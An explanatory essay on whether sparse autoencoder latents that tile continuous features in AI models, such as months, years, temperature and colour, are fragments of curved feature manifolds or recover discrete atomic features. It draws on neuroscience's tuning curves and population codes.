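# What neural population coding research implies for finding continuous features in AI models

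## Sparse dictionaries, population codes and the question

In a population code, many neurons jointly represent a single quantity, and each neuron responds to only part of that quantity's range. Neuroscientists have studied such codes for decades, including those for the orientation of an edge, the position of a rat and the direction of an arm movement. Researchers who study the internals of AI models have recently found something that looks similar. Their most widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), turns a model's internal activity into a long list of units. Where the model may represent one continuous quantity, the list often contains many units that each respond to a narrow part of its range. Anyone using an SAE to find out what a model represents needs to know whether those units are pieces of something larger or the real parts of the model.

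### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model takes in text as short chunks called tokens, and an image model takes in a picture as patches. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token or patch, often several thousand long. This list, treated as a vector, is called the activation. A feature is something the model represents, such as that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

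A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a large model seems to need far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions.

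This arrangement causes interference between features, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent. Measuring along either of the two far corners gives −0.81. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the other error too, but reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once, and it works much better in high dimensions because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues noted how close the idea is to population codes in neuroscience.

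Superposition leaves the analyst with a problem. The model's own neurons, meaning the individual coordinates of certain layers, often respond to several unrelated things. Classical methods such as principal component analysis do not help much either: as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. An SAE is a small separate network that gets around this limit. It rebuilds each activation x in two steps:

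z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength for each of a large number of latents, the units of the SAE, and the function σ sets most of those strengths to zero and lets none be negative. The second line is the SAE's decoder. Every latent has a fixed direction, one column of the matrix D, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant offset c. The whole set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

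‖x − x̂‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' strengths, and the number α sets how much accuracy training will give up to reduce it. The L1 penalty is known to make the strengths too low, because shrinking them reduces the penalty even when the same latents stay active. Many newer SAEs therefore replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the others to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents in its main experiments, with up to 64 active on any one token.

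Neither version of the training objective has a term for whether the model uses a direction or whether two latents belong together. The person who trains the SAE also chooses the number of latents. For these reasons, Shi and colleagues distinguish "latents" from "features" and treat whether they match as an open question. They cite a warning in the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

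In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trace the method to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 as a model of the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Most of the elements came out as short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the stimuli that drive cells in the visual cortex. So even in this early dictionary, each element covered part of a continuous quantity.

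### Tuning curves and population codes

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found those cells by accident. In 1958 they spent hours recording from a single cell in a cat's visual cortex that would not respond to spots of light or dark. As they slid another glass slide into the projector, "the cell went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words (quoted in the history *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, and only when the shadow was at a certain angle.

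A tuning curve plots such a cell's average response against the angle of the edge. Here the curve is bell-shaped, with its peak at the cell's preferred orientation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare this tuning to a radio set to one station. They also explain why one cell is not enough to identify the orientation. A cell that prefers vertical edges fires equally for an edge leaning 20° to the left and one leaning 20° to the right, but a second cell with a different preference can distinguish them. In the standard model, the cells' preferred orientations are spread over the full range, and the edge's orientation can be determined only from their joint responses, which together form a population code.

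The second classic case is place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered in the rat hippocampus in 1971. Each cell fires when the animal's head is in one area of its surroundings, the cell's place field, whichever way the animal is facing, and stays almost silent elsewhere. Together the fields are generally thought to cover the whole environment. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, experimenters can accurately estimate where a rat is from the firing of just 50 place cells at once, which is good evidence that position can be read from the group. Two cells with neighbouring place fields need not be neighbours in the hippocampus, according to the review *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, so the anatomy does not show which cells cover adjoining ground. Similarly, the numbering of latents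 in an SAE does not show which latents cover adjoining parts of a continuous feature.

The third case comes from the motor cortex, where Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded single cells while monkeys moved an arm in eight directions. About 75% of the cells changed their firing with direction in an orderly way, as Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, recount. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula for the tuning curve:

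f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θₚ)

Here θ is the direction of the movement, θₚ the cell's preferred direction, b its mean firing rate and k the increase over that mean at the peak. This is a very broad curve. A cell that prefers 0° still fires at b + 0.5k for a movement at 60°, and at exactly the same rate for one at −60°. A cell that prefers 90° tells the two apart, with b + 0.87k for the first movement and b − 0.87k for the second. (Georgopoulos used all the cells, adding up their preferred directions in proportion to their firing.)

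At any spot, only a small share of a rat's place cells is active, and the active set changes as the rat walks, whereas a large share of motor cortex cells is active in every movement, and how strongly each one fires changes. Much of the dispute about dictionaries is over which of these two patterns an SAE produces, and whether the model itself affects which one it is.

Neuroscientists have moved from studying single neurons towards studying the joint activity of many. As recordings grew to hundreds or thousands of neurons, researchers began to treat the activity of all of them at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *The geometry of cognition*, a review by Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), treats the two approaches as complementary levels of analysis. Each neuron's tuning curve shows what that neuron is selective for, and the shape that the points trace shows how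 the population as a whole arranges the values of the encoded quantity.

### Continuous features

If two motor cells have preferred directions of 0° and 90°, their firing rates, with each cell's mean subtracted, can be plotted as the point (k cos θ, k sin θ), where θ is the arm direction and k is the most each rate departs from its mean. As the arm direction turns through a full cycle, the point moves once around a circle. Arm direction is a simple example of a continuous feature, which is a feature whose values vary smoothly and trace a curve or surface in the space of activity.

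A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 because one number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2 because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. The gap between the two dimensions can be much larger. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that as tuning curves become narrower, the loop of population responses bends through more directions of the space, although a single angle still locates every point on it. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) apply the same distinction to methods, explaining that principal component analysis finds the larger flat space that contains a curved surface, but finding the surface itself takes nonlinear tools.

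Bhalla and colleagues found shapes of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures each form a smooth arrangement, with similar values close together. They and many others call such a shape a "feature manifold" or "concept manifold". In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up. Nobody has established that the shapes in real models strictly meet this definition, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the use of the word as partly convention and partly hope.

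An SAE can reconstruct a circle in at least two ways, capture and tiling. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active for every value and spans the whole curve. For a circle of radius 1, two latents are enough if their directions lie along the two axes of the plane, their strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, and the constant offset subtracts the extra 1 from each. The reconstruction is perfect, and both latents are active at all but two isolated angles. In tiling, each latent responds to its own stretch of a continuous feature. For example, twelve latents can have directions that point at the circle every 30°, with only the nearest one active at a time. This loses about 2% of the activation's squared length on average, and just under 7% at the worst points, halfway between two latents. It uses one active latent instead of two, but twelve dictionary entries instead of two. Someone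 who inspects the dictionary will find twelve entries that look like separate detectors and no entry for the circle.

Real dictionaries are less tidy than either toy example. Bhalla and colleagues, who borrowed the idea of tiling from neuroscience, examined the latents for calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B. These latents rise and fall smoothly over limited spans that overlap considerably, much like neurons' tuning curves.

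Splitting is the broader term for any case where one feature is spread over several latents, whether or not the feature lies on a curve. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of GPT-2 small in which a property with only two possible values, the relative position of names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary set of prompts. Finding many latents for what was expected to be a single feature is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the feature is continuous.

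### Where the analogy with neurons stops

A biological neuron corresponds more closely to one of the model's own artificial neurons than to an SAE latent. A biological neuron is a physical part of the brain that exists before any experiment and sends signals to other cells that affect the animal's behavior. A latent comes from a separate training run that an analyst sets up, and deleting the SAE doesn't change what the model computes. Training another SAE with a different size, sparsity or random starting point may also produce different latents, even though the model stays the same.

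Neuroscientists also infer some of what they study. An electrode picks up several cells at once, and Bayones and colleagues describe how software sorts the spikes by shape and assigns them to "putative" single neurons. The sorting can go wrong, but the spikes still come from real cells, whereas it is an open question whether a latent corresponds to anything real in the model.

Noise is the other big difference. An animal's neurons respond somewhat differently each time it sees the same picture, so a stimulus corresponds to a cloud of points, as Chung and Abbott put it. A neuron's tuning curve is an average over such repetitions. A model that receives the same text twice computes the same activation, apart from rounding. A "1987" latent's response varies between mentions of 1987 because the surrounding text differs. Its tuning curve is therefore an average over contexts, and its shape depends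 partly on which contexts the analyst picks.

Having many overlapping neurons is useful in part because their errors partly cancel. When the noise is independent from cell to cell, the population's Fisher information, a measure of how finely an observer could tell nearby values apart, is the sum of its members' information. Latents don't have this benefit, because the encoder computes all of them from the same activation. Ten overlapping latents therefore cannot contain any information about the year that the activation did not already contain. The overlap must have another explanation, either in the training objective or in the model. The geometry of tuning carries over much better, since it holds with or without noise.

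### What "spurious" could mean

People who doubt the narrow latents tend to call them "spurious" or "artefacts". These words cover at least three different complaints, each of which needs its own test.

One complaint is that the latent does not recur when somebody retrains the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found more recurrence in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The two studies used different models, and one used dictionaries eight times the size of the other's, so there is no single recurrence rate for SAEs in general.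 Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the latents that did not recur were individually different in every run but together filled much the same region of the activation space each time. A latent can therefore fail to recur because it was one of many possible ways to divide up real structure in the activations.

Passing the test also doesn't show that two dictionaries put their boundaries in the same places. Both studies used a similarity threshold, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted two latents as matching if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. Rotating the twelve tiles of the toy circle by 15° moves every boundary as far as possible from the old ones, but each new latent still has a cosine of 0.97 with its nearest predecessor, so all twelve would count as recurring.

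Another objection is that the model makes no separate use of the latent. One can test this by changing the activation along one latent's direction and checking whether the model's output changes in a way that it does not for neighbouring latents. For the two-valued property in GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that the ten or more latents play distinct roles, and did not find one. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a coarser version of the test on whole groups of latents. Removing latents that seldom recur barely affected the model's prediction of the next token, even when they removed four times as many of these as of the stable kind. This result bears on how much such latents matter, but it does not show whether the model treats any two of them differently.

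The last complaint is that labels mislead readers. Analysts usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a language model now usually writes the name. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE reconstructs that curve from 23 latents, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and party names such as "Petitioner" in legal opinions. None of the labels mentions rhyme. Each may accurately describe the inputs it came from, but a reader who went through all 23 would still not learn that the curve orders words by rhyme. Labels can also sound convincing when there is nothing to describe. Shi and colleagues cite an older experiment on the language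 model BERT, in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for the model's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions.

The three complaints do not always occur together in practice. In an experiment by David Chanin and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, Gemma 2 2B had to name the first letter of a word. The SAE had a latent for words beginning with S, but it did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that particular word did. Deleting the "short" latent there reduced the model's preference for the right letter by more than 6 units of log-odds, while deleting any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. So the output clearly depended on the "short" latent, but a reader who gave it the obvious label, "the word short", would miss that it carried the information about the letter S.

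### Three views of the narrow latents

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, hold that the continuous feature is the model's own unit and that the latents are fragments of it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue instead that models build their activations out of discrete "atomic" features, which good dictionaries recover. On this view, a curve would be a pattern that many atomic features form together. A third view treats the pieces and the curve as two valid descriptions of one code. It draws on Kriegeskorte and Wei, who show that a set of tuning curves determines the shape of a population's activity, but that many different sets produce the same shape.

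## The view that continuous features are the units and dictionaries break them up

Text about January resembles text about February and December more than it resembles text about June. A model that learns to predict text can use this by keeping its internal states for neighbouring months close together, which arranges the months in a loop with December next to January. Goodfire argues that models contain curves because the world has continuous structure, the training data reflects that structure, and training rewards models for reproducing it. The company's researchers point to loops for numbers and months in language models, smooth surfaces for colour in image models, and a curved arrangement of the tree of life in a model trained on genomes. If they are right, the loop of months is part of the model, and a dictionary with a dozen entries for different parts of the year has split it up.

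### Activations as sums of points on curves

Supporters of this view keep the idea that an activation is a sum of a few parts, and change what a part can be. In the older account, each part is a direction multiplied by a strength. Bhalla and colleagues replace the direction with a shape, in what they call the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ (i in S), with mᵢ ∈ Mᵢ and |S| ≪ N

The model has N low-dimensional shapes, M₁ to M_N. S is the small set of shapes present on the current input, and mᵢ is a point on shape i. For example, at the end of "It was 95 degrees that Friday", S might include a temperature curve and a weekday circle, and the activation would contain one point from each. A single direction is a special case where the shape is a straight ray from the origin and only the distance along it can vary. Because the new model includes the old one, it can always fit activations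 at least as well, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it.

Older methods for finding curved surfaces in data assume that every data point lies on one surface. Bhalla and colleagues point out that these methods cannot be used unchanged under this model, because each activation is a sum that draws on several surfaces at once.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same company, uses the model to explain what goes wrong in an SAE. A description of an activation must include which shapes are present and where the point lies on each. Few shapes are present at a time, so it makes sense to demand sparsity there. But locating a point on a shape may take several numbers, and there is no reason for most of them to be zero. An SAE demands sparsity in both cases, and penalizes a second active latent equally whether it signals a new feature or helps locate a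 point on one already present.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let M be a continuous feature with embedding dimension k, and subtract any constant offset. An SAE captures M at precision ε if there is one fixed group G of k latents such that, for every point m on M,

‖m − Σ zⱼ(m) dⱼ‖ ≤ ε (j in G)

where zⱼ(m) is the strength of latent j at that point and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The other latents may be active too, but the group has to manage without them.

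When capture fails, the remaining cases differ in which latents are active together. For every pair of latents a and b, Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling Jₐᵦ from the record of which latents were active on which inputs. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence of all the others. (The couplings come from the Ising model of magnetism, which the researchers also use to regroup latents into whole features.) The signed cohesion ρ of a group is the average sign of the couplings over all its pairs, so it runs from −1 to +1. With a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the definitions are:

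| Regime | Size of the group | Signed cohesion | Example on a circle (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | ρ ≥ τ | 2 latents, both active almost everywhere |
| Shattering | much larger than k | ρ ≤ −τ | 12 latents, one active at a time |
| Dilution | much larger than k | between −τ and τ | 12 latents, four active at a time |

The last row shows why dilution is hard to identify. Suppose that each of the twelve latents is active over 120° of the circle, and that two latents have a positive coupling if their active ranges overlap and a negative one otherwise. Of the 66 pairs, 36 are then positive and 30 negative, so ρ is 0.09. A search for latents that always appear together will miss this group, and so will a search for latents that never do. This is why Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability. Under their definitions, the analyst chooses τ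 and decides how much larger than k counts as "much larger", so a borderline group could be classified either way.

### When a dictionary must capture a curve

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture must happen under certain conditions. Suppose a continuous feature lies in a flat k-dimensional space, and the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that space. The dictionary's coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If μ is below 1/(2k − 1) and the SAE reconstructs every point of the feature to within an error of λ, then those k latents alone reconstruct the feature with an error proportional to λ.

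The proof works because directions that are far apart cannot easily replace one another. Every point of the feature has an exact code that uses only the k latents in the group. If the SAE finds a different sparse code for the same point, both codes must produce nearly the same activation, so their difference must produce an activation near zero. In a dictionary of low coherence, this requires the latents outside the group to have very small strengths. Their total strength is at most a multiple of λ, and the multiple grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1). The number of active latents also has to suit k. With fewer than k, the SAE can't represent every point, and with many more, little prevents it from using latents outside the group.

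These conditions are demanding. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, which means that no two directions anywhere in the dictionary may be closer than about 70°. For a torus with embedding dimension 4, the limit is about 82°. A dictionary that tiles a circle with twelve latents breaks the condition, since neighbouring tiles are 30° apart. The theorem also assumes that the k spanning latents exist, which training would have to produce. It takes the strengths from a search procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, not from the SAE's own encoder. The theorem therefore establishes that a dictionary of single directions can capture a curve, but leaves open whether training will produce such a dictionary.

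That search procedure allows negative strengths, which a standard SAE does not. Two directions with non-negative strengths can reach only the wedge between them, which can't contain a circle around the origin. A constant offset solves the problem if the circle is part of every activation. If the circle is present on only a few inputs, the offset is wrong on all the others, and the SAE needs at least three directions. Fel and colleagues similarly point out that a ReLU confines a group of latents to a cone when the feature may need the full subspace. Some of the splitting of circles may therefore come from requiring non-negative strengths rather than from requiring sparsity.

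### A test with known curves

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from shapes they chose. They made six variants each of eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the resulting 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They scaled all the shapes to the same average size, because otherwise the SAE would have used most of its capacity on the large ones. Each activation in the evaluation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

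They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, varying the number of latents that could be active at once from 3 to 25. To score capture, they chose the n latents whose directions best explained one shape's contribution, switched off all the others, and measured how much of the contribution's variance the remaining latents reconstructed. An SAE has captured the shape if the score is near 1 when n equals the shape's embedding dimension.

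The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use an intermediate number of latents. They shattered the shapes when they could use very few and diluted them when they could use many. The couplings between latents fell into the cleanest blocks when about 8 to 16 latents could be active. This is close to what the theory predicts, since four shapes drawn at random from this collection have embedding dimensions that add up to 10.5 on average.

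The experiment made the SAEs' task easier by using a space much less crowded than a language model's is thought to be. All 48 shapes together have 126 embedding dimensions, just under the 128 available. But the SAEs had 512 latents, about four times what capture would need if negative strengths were allowed. This left plenty of spare latents for tiling, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

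Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on a mixture of straight and curved features. The latents that best matched a feature recovered about 53% of its variance on average, against a ceiling of 99%. Their own block-sparse method, which trains latents in groups, recovered 93% to 97%. In both experiments, the researchers generated the data from the additive mixture, so the results are good evidence of what an SAE does to curves when an activation contains them, but they don't test whether real activations are built this way.

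### The test on Llama 3.1 8B

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues took activations from layer 19, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of text: standard (with an L1 penalty), TopK, BatchTopK (which shares a budget of active latents across many tokens), JumpReLU (which treats a latent as active only if it passes a threshold), and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the standard design had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the activations' variance, so poor reconstruction can't be the main reason for the results.

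Six of the nine continuous features came from sentence templates. The template "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", filled with 150 different temperatures, gave a line. Times and days of the week gave a circle, and 199 calendar years gave a helix. The other templates covered colour, age and geography. For formality, sentence length and political leaning, the researchers used existing collections of text, and they expanded the political one with the language model GPT-5. A template keeps the surrounding words constant, which makes the shape easy to see but may also make it tidier than it would be in ordinary writing.

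None of this produced compact capture. The share of variance explained kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents into the group, and levelled off only when the group was well above the feature's embedding dimension in size, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Their curve averages over features and designs, so some SAE may still have come close to capturing some feature.

The tuning curves show what the extra latents responded to. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents against the calendar year. Most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, which became active once every ten years. A final-digit latent covers many separate stretches of the curve, so it is not a tile in the simplest sense. If the helix makes one turn per decade, 1987 and 1997 lie one above the other, and a single direction can pick out that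 side of every turn, which would explain the final-digit latents. But the plot also fits the view that the model stores years as a combination of discrete features, since decade and final digit are the features one would expect on that view.

The weekday results are harder to explain without attributing them to the SAE. The researchers sampled points throughout the small space around the weekday circle and coloured each one by its most active latent. The latents divided the space by day, but the shape of the borders depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, whereas SAEs with an L1 penalty divided the space along flat boundaries. All the SAEs received activations from the same layer of the same model, so the differences between their borders must come from the SAEs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type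 of SAE builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions shape what the SAE can detect.

### What splitting would explain

If dictionaries split continuous features, that would explain three common complaints about SAEs: dictionaries are inconsistent with one another, single latents steer models poorly, and automatic labels are misleading. Bhalla and colleagues have direct evidence on only part of this explanation.

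They tested the disagreement between dictionaries most directly by comparing SAEs of different designs, using a method that finds the best overall matching between two sets of latents. The decoder directions matched weakly, and so did the latents' activity on random text. The match became strong when they restricted the comparison to the points of one continuous feature. Different SAEs therefore divide the curve differently but agree on its layout, as one would expect if the curve belongs to the model and the divisions come from the SAEs. However, they compared only different designs, and the better-known instability between retraining runs could have further causes. A dictionary also contains many latents that belong to no known curve, and splitting can't explain their instability unless most of them belong to curves nobody has found.

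To steer with a latent, one adds its decoder direction to the activation to try to change the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues cite work in which simple baselines beat SAEs at this. Splitting a continuous feature across latents could explain the result, though this is an inference. For example, take a point at 0° on a circle of radius 1 and add the direction of the latent for 90°. At strength 1, the point moves to 45° and its distance from the centre grows to 1.41. At strength 3, it reaches 72° and its distance grows to 3.16. It never reaches 90°, because the old value is still in the sum. Straight-line steering failed in Goodfire's small model of a car on a hill, where the line between two positions passed through states with garbled output, but that experiment did not involve an SAE. An obvious test would be to compare steering with single latents on straight features and on curved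 ones, which Bhalla and colleagues did not do.

The evidence about labels consists of examples. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research, shows latents along the temperature curve. One at the cold end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two latents lie on one scale. The post compares this to blind men each touching one part of an elephant. The temperature labels are a mild case, since most readers would guess that cold and heat belong together, whereas nobody could have guessed the rhyme curve from its 23 labels. Nobody at Goodfire has reported how often real dictionaries resemble the rhyme case, so the frequency is unknown.

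Splitting could also make bigger dictionaries less useful for finding rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts a model of how a network allocates its capacity and finds several regimes, in one of which continuous features have a pathological effect on how SAEs scale. The toy circle illustrates the danger. Going from 12 tiles to 24 reduces the average loss from about 2.3% of the circle's squared length to 0.6%, or 0.14% per added latent. Giving a latent to a straight feature of the same size that occurs a thousand times less often would reduce the loss by only 0.1%. Training would therefore add all 12 extra tiles before it gave the rare feature its first latent. This would be a serious problem for anyone who enlarges a dictionary to find rare and dangerous features, but it depends on how common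 and how large the curves are in a real model, which the toy example can't show.

### How far its supporters go

Goodfire's complaint about SAEs is that no single latent reveals a whole curve, although the dictionary still contains the information. Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs "don't lose manifold geometry so much as fragment it". Bhalla and colleagues found that, in Llama, reconstructions approximated each curve piece by piece as they used more latents, until the pieces covered the whole curve. Goodfire still recommends SAEs as a useful tool for people who keep this limitation in mind.

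Bhalla and colleagues treat the word "manifold" as partly a hope. Fel and colleagues call the additive mixture a hypothesis about activations and do not assert that real ones satisfy it exactly. Their method also assumes that each feature stays within a flat space of few dimensions, which rules out curves that bend through hundreds of directions. They say only that they expect trained models to avoid such curves because they would increase interference.

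Fel and colleagues are less cautious about InceptionV1, an older image model with a well-known family of neurons that detect curved lines at different orientations. SAEs trained on this model have latents that do the same and fill most of the gaps between the neurons' orientations. Fel and colleagues call this multiplicity of latents an artefact of the SAE method and "not a property of the network", and they show that a single block of their own method stays active for every orientation. But the neurons are part of the network, and each of them also responds to its own narrow range, so the division into narrow ranges existed before anyone trained an SAE. Fel and colleagues reply that the neurons, too, give only a fractured view of one continuous feature. That may be true, but it describes what the neurons have in common and does not make their narrow tuning an artefact of the SAE.

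Not all researchers at Goodfire start from curves, either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Three of the five authors also worked on the study of SAEs and curves. Treating neurons as the units is compatible with the work on curves if neurons do the computing and their joint output represents a quantity as a curve. It conflicts with the stronger view that the curve is the only real unit and everything narrower is a fragment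 of it.

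## The view that discrete features come first and curves follow from them

A ring in a plot of activations does not prove that the model contains a ring. Suppose a model has four separate features, for winter, spring, summer and autumn, whose directions are all at right angles to one another. Let θ be the time of year as an angle, with midwinter at 0° and the middle of spring at 90°, and let the strength of each feature be

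zᵢ = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the middle of its season. A text set one month after midwinter, at 30°, then has winter at 0.87, spring at 0.5 and the other two at zero. Winter's strength minus summer's is always cos θ, and spring's minus autumn's is always sin θ, so the two differences together trace a circle. Principal component analysis would pick out exactly these two combinations, and its plot would show a perfect circle accounting for 84% of the variance. The circle appears only because neighbouring seasons overlap in when they are active.

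Features that are strictly on or off can produce the same circle on average. If the winter feature is on in 87% of the texts set at 30° and the spring feature is on in 50% of them, the average activation for that date lies on the circle, even though each text falls on one of nine points in the plot. An analyst who averages over many texts for each date would see a smooth loop whether the features are graded or strictly on or off.

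### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues take the older account of features as directions and make it precise enough to test. They assume that a model's activation on an input x is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The a's are fixed directions, one for each of M atomic features. The z's are the features' strengths, which are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions, but the directions must differ enough that two different sparse sets of strengths never give nearly the same activation.

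They prove from this that the atoms are essentially unique. Among dictionaries that meet the same requirements and reproduce every activation exactly, none uses fewer active entries per input, and any with fewer entries in total must have at least twice as many active on some input. The theorem therefore does not rule out capture of the toy circle, which replaces twelve tiles with two latents but raises the number active from one to two.

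The mathematics is weakest for the features that would have to form curves. The proof also assumes that features combine freely, so that for any K of them, some inputs activate exactly that set. Winter and summer never occur together in the example above, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A companion theorem, about what an SAE will find, requires the strengths of the active features to take every combination of values, but winter's strength at a given date determines spring's.

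That companion theorem, the "recovery principle", makes the theory testable. It holds that an SAE with only m latents recovers the most common atoms, and that larger SAEs keep those and add rarer ones. The theorem guarantees recovery of any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Small and large SAEs should therefore share many latents, and so should SAEs trained on different texts. A large enough SAE should also contain both a broad feature and narrower versions of it.

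Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latent directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%).

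Their most interesting result is that a broad latent can split as the SAE grows and then return in a much larger one. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent was active instead. With 131,072, a general "a" latent was back, and active on 95%. Peng and colleagues explain that a medium-sized dictionary saves entries by merging the direction for "a" with the directions for narrower prefixes, while a larger one has room to list them separately. The dip vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so the sparsity setting may explain much of this splitting. Prefixes form a hierarchy, however, so a broad latent may not return in the same way for a continuous feature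 such as temperature.

### Months and colours without directions

If the strengths of the atoms hold all the information in an activation, any curve in the activations should also appear in the strengths alone. Peng and colleagues checked this in an appendix by discarding the directions. They gave the Gemini model the 366 dates of a leap year as text, without a year, and recorded the strengths of twelve month-related latents from the largest SAE. Principal component analysis of the resulting 366-by-12 table recovered the kind of curve they had found in the raw 3,072-dimensional embeddings.

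The colour analysis started from 865 named colours, written as the hexadecimal codes that web designers use. Removing duplicates and colours that were too pale, dark or grey left 374. The strengths of eight latents were enough to recover the arrangement of these colours. The same latents also responded to colours in multilingual text and in paintings, although the SAE's training data contained no paintings. This makes it unlikely that the latents detect only patterns in the codes.

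The experiment shows that a few overlapping units can produce a curve in a real model's data. It doesn't show that the units came first, because a dictionary whose units tile a real circle would give the same result. Those units would become active in turn as the date moved through the year, and a plot of their strengths would again show a loop. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and the colour filter by exploratory inspection, so the result is weak evidence of how many latents an arbitrary curve would need.

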